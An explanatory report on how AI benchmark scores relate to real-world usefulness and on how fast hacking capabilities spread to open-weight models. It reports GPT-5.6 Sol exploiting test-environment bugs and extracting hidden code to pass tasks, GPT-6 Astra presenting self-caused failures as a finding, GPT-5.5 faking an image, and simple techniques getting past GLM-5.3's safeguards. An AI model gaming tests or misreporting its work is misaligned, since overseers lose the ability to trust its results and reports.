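The retry calculation overestimates success when failures have a common cause. If a 5% success rate means that the agent always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest, retrying doesn't help. If it has a 10% chance on half the tasks and none on the other half, 60 tries succeed on about 50% of tasks instead of 95%. The Codex results from 2021 fit this pattern. If each try had been independent, with a 28.8% chance of success on every problem, 100 tries would have solved practically all the problems instead of 70.2%. Changing the prompt or switching to another model may help by removing the cause of the earlier failures.

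Retrying is also limited by the money and time each try takes and the harm a failure does. An average of 20 tries is practical if each one costs a few cents of computing and a failure does no harm. If each try takes a week in a laboratory, the first success takes about five months on average. A driverless car that crashes cannot undo the crash by trying again.

Detection can end the attempts early. Suppose each failure has a probability *d* of alerting someone who then puts a stop to the whole effort. The chance of succeeding before that happens, however many tries the user is willing to make, is:

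p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

With *p* at 5% and *d* at 1%, the chance is 84%. It drops to 34% when *d* is 10%, and if every failure alerts someone, it is 5%, the same as for a single try. The chance falls below half roughly when a failure is more likely to alert someone than a try is to succeed. That may be the case for an intruder in a well-monitored network, but it isn't for someone testing an attack on their own copy of the software.

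Finally, the user has to recognise a success. The same formula applies if *d* now stands for the chance that a check wrongly passes a bad result. With a 5% success rate and a check that passes 10% of bad results but never rejects a good one, the first result to pass is right only 34% of the time. More tries don't raise that figure, since they add false passes along with successes.

Automatic checks can also pass runs that cheated, and retrying makes this problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same harness. A user who runs such a model 60 times and keeps whatever passes may select a run that cheated instead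 of one that solved the task.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that a prompt to reconsider can lead models to spoil correct answers, so asking a model to check its own work is not a dependable solution. Some work can only be checked well by an expert, and each additional attempt takes more of that expert's time. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

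## Why test results and real work diverge

A system can pass a test every time and still be of little use at work, because the test may measure something other than the ability people care about. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a score reflects that ability. The construct is the ability itself, such as skill at software engineering, which nobody can observe directly. A test's validity depends on which ability it is used to measure. A written driving exam is a good test of whether someone knows the rules of the road, but it doesn't reliably show whether they can drive.

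Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a benchmark score as a sum:

s = q + ξ + ε ÷ B

Here *q* is the system's true quality, ξ is a systematic bias and ε is random noise. *B* measures how well the questions separate the leading models. It falls as models improve, because a question that every leading model answers correctly no longer separates them. Better questions reduce the noise but don't remove the bias. Esposito and Zhang focus mainly on inflated scores, but the bias can also lower scores.

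Many benchmarks have problems. In October 2026 the research institute Epoch AI reported that it had reviewed eight and judged one sound and three flawed. It lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### What pushes scores up and down

Test questions, or close paraphrases of them, often leak into training data, so a model may remember an answer instead of working it out. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 bug reports and feature requests. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that leaks and faulty test design had limited the benchmark's value for measuring frontier models (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

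Developers can also train a model to do well on a test without seeing its questions. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of multiple-choice medical exams, where a model scores higher by always guessing. But a doctor using the same model needs to know when it is unsure.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found signs of such specialisation. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to estimate a single ability number for each of 179 models. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their ability numbers predicted, and lower on a benchmark that uses images. The ability number explained 85% of the variation in models' time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Predicting horizons from SWE-bench Verified alone was less accurate than assuming every model had the average horizon. Forecasters therefore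 have reason to trust a rise across many benchmarks much more than a jump on one.

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real ones. They come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, and usually with an automatic grader that checks only what its designers thought to check.

Other features of testing make scores too low. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training that people use to bring out what a model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a test and the score it could reach with better elicitation. For GPT-6 Astra with a plain harness on ARC-AGI-3, the gap was at least 37 percentage points.

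Testers rarely pay to get the best possible performance out of a model on every task. Kapoor and colleagues cite an Anthropic project that spent about $20,000 to have Claude agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Few testers could afford to spend that much on each of hundreds of tasks for a dozen models.

Whether an obstacle such as a login puzzle should count against a model depends on the user. Someone at the keyboard can solve the puzzle in seconds, so a test that ends at the puzzle underestimates what that person could do with the model. But a company that wants to run a thousand agents unattended has to count getting stuck there as a real failure.

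### Programming: passing tests, getting accepted and saving time

SWE-bench Verified counts a task as solved when the new code passes automatic tests. In a real project, a maintainer, one of the people who look after the code, must also accept the change. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

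The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with 34% of its changes accepted scored 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 points below benchmark scores. The unadjusted gap was 35 points, so about a third of that gap came from the maintainers judging more strictly or less consistently than in the original decisions, which would have affected human code too.

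Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Some were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem. Changes that failed the tests were rarely acceptable. In a small check, the maintainers found an acceptable one for only one of 27 issues.

METR does not regard the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and revises. Better prompts would probably fix many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the gap may have changed since. METR also found that acceptance was rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but that result was weak and mostly disappeared when METR included only models that were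 the best available at their release.

Code that a maintainer accepts doesn't necessarily save anyone time. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers worked on established open-source projects they had known for five years on average, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the trial's summary.

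Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. The best models at the time could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own.

The result applies to programmers who knew their code extremely well, but METR's time horizons compare agents with newcomers to a project, who have much more to gain from help. So a model could have a long time horizon and still slow these programmers down.

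METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18% (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits' time by 4% (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

The true savings were probably larger, because programmers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Others declined to take part, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

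A trial can understate how much time AI saves if programmers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves half an hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two. If the programmer keeps those two out of the trial, it measures a saving of 5%, although AI would save 22% of the total time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a hint of this in METR's data: AI saved about 12% on the submitted tasks where programmers had expected a substantial gain, compared with 6% overall.

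The programmers' reluctance to work without AI is good evidence that they had adopted it, but only moderate evidence that it had become useful, because the first trial showed that programmers can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them.

### When the public uses a chatbot

People who rely on a model can also fail to benefit from much of its ability. Researchers at the University of Oxford led by Andrew Bean tested this with 1,298 members of the British public, who read descriptions of medical problems, then decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

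When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and some didn't act on a correct suggestion.

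These were 2024 models, and a newer one may ask better questions. But a higher score on a medical exam would not show whether it does, because exam questions already include all the relevant symptoms. In real use, selecting and reporting those symptoms is part of the task.

### Freelance and office work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers on the website Upwork were paid to do, including 3D models, floor plans, animations, sound effects and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files the freelancer got. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

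At the launch in late 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. Of the failures, 45.6% involved amateurish work and 35.7% involved missing or unfinished pieces. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's comparisons, cited in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The same comparisons put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21% each.

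Better elicitation accounts for some of the early rise. At launch, agents had a budget of $30 per project. For the later tests, the Center for AI Safety raised this to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and allowed up to 24 hours. It also supplied more than 30 professional programs and added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The models and the set-up changed together, so it is impossible to tell from the scores how much each contributed. The original 2.5% accurately measured those agents in that set-up, but it was a poor guide to what buyers would be able to get within a year.

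Success rates also need to be read alongside costs. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 limit on every project, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average project's price of $633. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished below the limit, but the client would also have had to pay someone to identify the successful work.

The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It set the judge's pass mark so that the overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then used the judge on two newer models.

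| Model | Success rate, human evaluators | Success rate, AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it would be useful for comparing two agents, but it failed to measure how much work they could do. One reason is that judging a project properly requires opening its files in professional software, a skill the models lack. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a bathroom, and anyone who opened its 3D model could see that the two didn't match.

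METR's time horizons also don't apply to all kinds of work. Agents' success on RLI projects did not fall as the projects got longer for people, and if anything rose slightly. A model can fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional transcribes quickly, but may finish in minutes digital art that would take a person hours. Forecasters therefore can't apply the reliability delays from software tasks to freelance work in general.

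Even a score of 100% on RLI would not mean that AI could replace freelancers, because the benchmark excludes projects that involve talking to the client, physical work or results that take a long time to judge. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on RLI and two similar benchmarks rise, but they consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI can do a whole job.

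To get closer to a whole job, Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a word limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

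In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the employee standard. However, Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will keep showing failure even as AI takes over more of the work.

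### What a single real-world trial can show

Kapoor and colleagues propose a different kind of test called an open-world evaluation. Testers give an agent one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, usually in a real setting with live services. People may step in to clear obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. The testers read the agent's logs closely instead of relying on a single score. The group runs such tests regularly through a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). Its first experiment produced the iPhone app that an agent built and published for about $1,000.

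The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had its own virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, Gmail and GitHub. The team made two practice runs that stopped before submission. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later.

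People intervened five times. All but the help with login details was unavoidable, because Apple requires a person for certain steps or because OpenClaw had crashed. During the wait, the agent, unprompted, found a cheaper way to check on the review, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that such a trial gives early warning, because what an agent can do once under favourable conditions may soon become common. They told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing so that it could prepare for large numbers of automated submissions. Setting up the computer and accounts took about eight hours of human work and $50, but a spammer would need to do this only once. Writing and submitting the app cost $25, and a spammer could check on the review far less often than the team did. Submitting apps in bulk would therefore be cheap even without a better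 model.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that one success reveals little about typical performance. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out only success rates below 5%. If several teams try similar experiments and only the successful ones publish, a published success rules out even less. Apple's reviewers also raised no objections, so the trial did not test whether the agent could respond to a rejection.

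Work that counts as a success can also have serious flaws. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot contains obvious formatting errors. Anthropic's compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC, a standard compiler, with optimisations switched off. Once the project reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else.

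How much these objections matter depends on what someone wants to know. Apple has good reason to act on one success, because a spammer can submit many apps and lose little when most of them fail. A business deciding whether to promise apps to paying clients needs the success rate, which one trial can't provide. A few memorable successes also can't establish that such demonstrations soon become common. A fair test would be to list demonstrations when they appear, then count how many became routine and how quickly.

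### When to mark a score down or up

The right correction depends on how the intended use differs from the test.

| Difference between test and use | Correction to the score | Size, where someone has measured it |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic grader replaces the people who must accept the work | Down | 24 points on SWE-bench Verified; a factor of 2.3 to 2.9 on RLI |
| An untrained person stands between the model and the result | Down | From 94.9% to under 34.5% in the medical trial |
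| The questions, or similar ones, were in the training data | Down | Varies, and is hard to measure from outside |
| The user can give feedback and ask for revisions | Up | Unknown for SWE-bench Verified |
| The user has a better harness or a larger budget | Up | 37 points for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |

If a model scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified and METR's average gap still holds, a manager can expect to accept roughly 36% of its first drafts without changes. If a programmer reviews each draft and sends it back with comments, more tasks should end in acceptable code, but the reviews take up the programmer's time. A skilled team with a better harness may get more than 60% from the same model, unless leaked answers inflated the original score.

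A low score on a newly released model should usually be adjusted upward when the testers used a small budget, a plain harness or a single attempt, and when users can easily check the results. Users can change all of those conditions within weeks, without waiting for a new model. The causes of an inflated score are harder for them to remove. Memorised answers won't help a model solve new problems, and better prompting won't supply facts that a patient forgot to mention.

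Both corrections can apply to the same result. RLI's 2.5% at launch underestimated what agents would do with better tools, but overestimated the share of all freelance work they could take over, since the index left out jobs that involve dealing with clients. These errors don't cancel, because they concern different questions. An employer planning this year's budget mostly needs the downward corrections, while scores that are too low are the greater concern for someone using hacking or biology tests to estimate what a skilled, well-funded attacker could do.

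## How fast a capability spreads beyond its developer

A skilled, well-funded attacker still has to get hold of a capable model. Usually the developer's staff get a new capability first, then chosen partners, then ordinary customers, whose requests the developer can monitor and block. Rival developers build models of similar strength, and some of them publish the weights (the model's parameters). Later, smaller models that run on a home computer can do the same work. Someone who stole the weights could skip most of these steps. Of these steps, publishing the weights affects misuse the most, because the developer permanently loses control of the model.

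### The path of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic did not plan to release it generally, and said it first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous output of such models.

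Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). It gave a less restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, only to selected partners. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview.

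GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In late September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived.

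| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| By March | Anthropic's staff and some partners | Before it |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | 0 |
| 9 June | Anthropic's customers, through Fable 5 with safeguards | 63 |
| 14 August | Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service, through GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| 28 August | Anyone with enough hardware, through GLM-5.3's weights | 143 |

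How close GLM-5.3 came depends on the test. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, along with the patch that fixes each one. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can, and its score is the share of 16 attack milestones it reaches across all the flaws. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the test on several models for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and later added Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The GLM-5.3 score is Z.ai's own, from the documentation published with the model, as reported in *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026).

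| Model | Type of release | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Partners only, April 2026 | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | General, April 2026 | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights, June 2026 | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights, planned for late July 2026 | 32% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights, August 2026 | 54.4% | Z.ai |

Z.ai's tests seem to produce slightly higher scores than CAISI's, since Z.ai scored GLM-5.2 at 24.4%, above CAISI's figure. A similar correction to GLM-5.3's score would put it at roughly 48% to 51%, above GPT-5.5 and below Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) likewise describes GLM-5.3's result in Anthropic's tests as near Mythos Preview's, not equal to it.

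GLM-5.3 was probably further behind on a wider range of hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* places it level with the best closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So within five months, an open-weight model had nearly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks, but probably not at hacking in general.

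### Why followers catch up while leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of this process. A developer spends an amount of money *i* on computing power for training. The price of hardware determines how many operations that buys, and the quality of the training methods determines how well the resulting model performs:

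performance = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders keep advancing and usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

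Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that better methods halved the operations needed for one image recognition task every nine months. Those rates are equivalent to gains of 1.41 and 2.52 times a year, or 3.56 times together:

cost after *t* years = $100 million ÷ 3.56^*t*

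| Years from now | Cost of the same capability | Spending today that would match a $100 million budget then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $28 million | $356 million |
| 2 | $7.9 million | $1.3 billion |
| 3 | $2.2 million | $4.5 billion |
| 4 | $620,000 | $16 billion |
| 5 | $174,000 | $57 billion |

A developer with $10 million can afford the capability after 1.8 years, and one with $1 million after 3.6 years. This implies that the cost falls about 3.6-fold a year, which is plausible for the period Pilz and colleagues studied. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of what GPT-3 cost in 2020, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

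The basic model assumes that budgets stay fixed, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that developers can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues discuss what happens when each assumption fails. Leaders have raised their budgets, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4, and they keep many of their methods secret, both of which tend to widen their lead. But followers can catch up completely on tasks with a natural ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where accuracy passed 99% two decades ago.

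A leading developer's advantage doesn't necessarily protect people from a follower's model, because an attacker needs only a model capable enough for the attack, even if it is far behind the frontier. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers could use their stronger models for defence, for instance to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model might not help find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

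Followers have recently caught up much faster than the example implies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as many. Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index of general ability, compared with GPT-5's 150.0. At the example's rate, better methods would take more than two and a half years to cut the required operations to an eleventh.

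One possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article from August 2026, treats distillation as a minor factor and puts more weight on release schedules. American developers often test a finished model for months before releasing it, while Z.ai probably takes days and can spend the extra time improving its model. Z.ai says its GLM-5.3 model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 but had much more post-training, which follows the initial training on large amounts of data. By Z.ai's figures, this more than doubled the model's ExploitBench score in two months, without the cost of training a new base model.

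### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from three to twelve months. The upper end is for models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one of the more detailed studies of hacking ability. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched one from five months earlier.

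AISI also tested whether the models could complete a full attack on a simulated company network, which has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks to test on, and because it cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. AISI's combined estimate of the lag is four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

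CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models on nine current benchmarks and several older ones. It used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

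Another method measures the time between the first closed model reaching a given benchmark score and the first open-weight model reaching it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores 4.3 months later. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 such pairs, the lag in the first half of 2026 was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers don't have.

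| Date of estimate | What the testers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Models that run on one gaming card, on general benchmarks (Epoch AI) | 6 to 12 months |
| October 2025 | General ability index (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| First half of 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| First half of 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| May 2026 | General ability index (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
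| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability (CAISI) | 6 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking (CAISI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of benchmark probably explains much of the disagreement. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. The gap is narrower on GPQA Diamond partly because both models are close to the maximum score, but leaked questions and training for the test can also raise scores on public benchmarks. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 was better at coding than Opus 4.7, but CAISI found it well behind the older Opus 4.6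 on PortBench.

Private tests can exaggerate how far open-weight models lag. Testers often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. It grows each day without a new open-weight release, then drops when a strong one comes out. AISI and CAISI both measured the lag from the release of GLM-5.2, when it was at a low point. An average over several months, like Epoch's, also includes weaker releases.

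Even with a fixed method, an estimate for a single model is rough. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November, so Kimi K2.6 was between five and eight months behind. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the top is about level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later. Some of the uncertainty probably affects every model's score in the same way, so the gap between two models is less uncertain than either score.

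All of these estimates measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model. A threat modeller wants to know when open-weight models will match today's best closed model. The answers differ if the lag is changing, and the evidence on that is mixed. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed since 2025, but on the 17 benchmarks, the general lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. AISI also warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The following month, GLM-5.3 nearly repeated one of those jumps, in building attacks.

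### Cheap hardware and falling prices

Published weights are useful only to people who can run them. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, and according to Cornelißen, running it takes at least 217 GB of memory, about as much as seven of the best gaming graphics cards have together. A criminal group could buy or rent that hardware, but few individuals have it at home.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a model from the South Korean company LG scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview's skills, a gaming card could run a model with those skills between October 2026 and April 2027. Those dates may be too early, because the lag was measured on exam questions and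 ratings of chatbot answers, not long hacking tasks. Epoch also cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

Most users don't need their own hardware, because they can pay a company to run the model. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt on its simulated network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far through the network as the other models. A fairer comparison uses short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, which cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents each with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

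The price of a given ability also falls after release. Gundlach and colleagues found that it typically dropped five- to tenfold a year on several benchmarks. To separate the causes, they looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can host and so have to price competitively, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. The price of the lowest level of performance they tracked fell only 1.7-fold a year. The cost of running the newest models on a benchmark has stayed flat or risen, because they are often larger and reason at greater length. Falling prices therefore help an attacker who needs a fixed level of ability, but may not help one who always wants the newest model.

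### Unreleased models and the preparation window

Nearly all the published lags leave out the time a developer had its model before releasing or announcing it. If a developer finishes a model three months before release and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the full lag is seven months. According to Interconnects, OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have much better internal models than Z.ai and Moonshot AI. The true lag between the most advanced laboratories and the best open-weight model is therefore probably longer than any figure in the table.

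A longer full lag helps defenders only if they can use the time. AISI describes the lag as a preparation window, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities may become available without the same safeguards. In the seven-month example, defenders have the full seven months if they get the model as soon as it is finished, but only four if the developer keeps it to itself until release.

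For the organisations in Project Glasswing, the window lasted at least 143 days, and several weeks longer for those that had Mythos Preview before the announcement. Fasano and colleagues say that the project's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's other customers had 80 days between the release of Fable 5 and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and Fable 5's safeguards could interfere with legitimate security work. On 6 October, 39 days after the weights were released, Anthropic expanded the programme that gives vetted security professionals access to its strongest models with fewer restrictions.

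If a closed model's safeguards fail, attackers can use its capabilities before an open-weight model matches them. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer layer of safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers cannot do that. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on the protected Claude models they tested. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. Still, CAISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of ten attack-building tasks, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals. For an attacker who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards, a weaker open-weight model may be the most useful one available.

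After a flaw is found, someone also has to write a fix, and users have to install it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the code for the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Defenders therefore have a second, shorter window for each flaw, between publishing a fix and getting it onto users' computers.

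## Whether slow adoption reflects organisations or missing capability

Strong models now reach ordinary customers within months, but most people and firms still use them lightly at work. Firms may not yet have reorganised to use what they can buy, or the models may still be unable to do most of the work. Which explanation is right matters for misuse as well as for economic forecasts, because a criminal gang can ignore a company's procurement rules but can't easily make up for an ability that a model lacks.

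### How much people use AI at work

The US Census Bureau has regularly asked businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Earlier figures aren't comparable, because the old question covered only the production of goods and services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that the broader wording raised the share from about 10% to about 18%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that since 19 October the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI because of an executive order.

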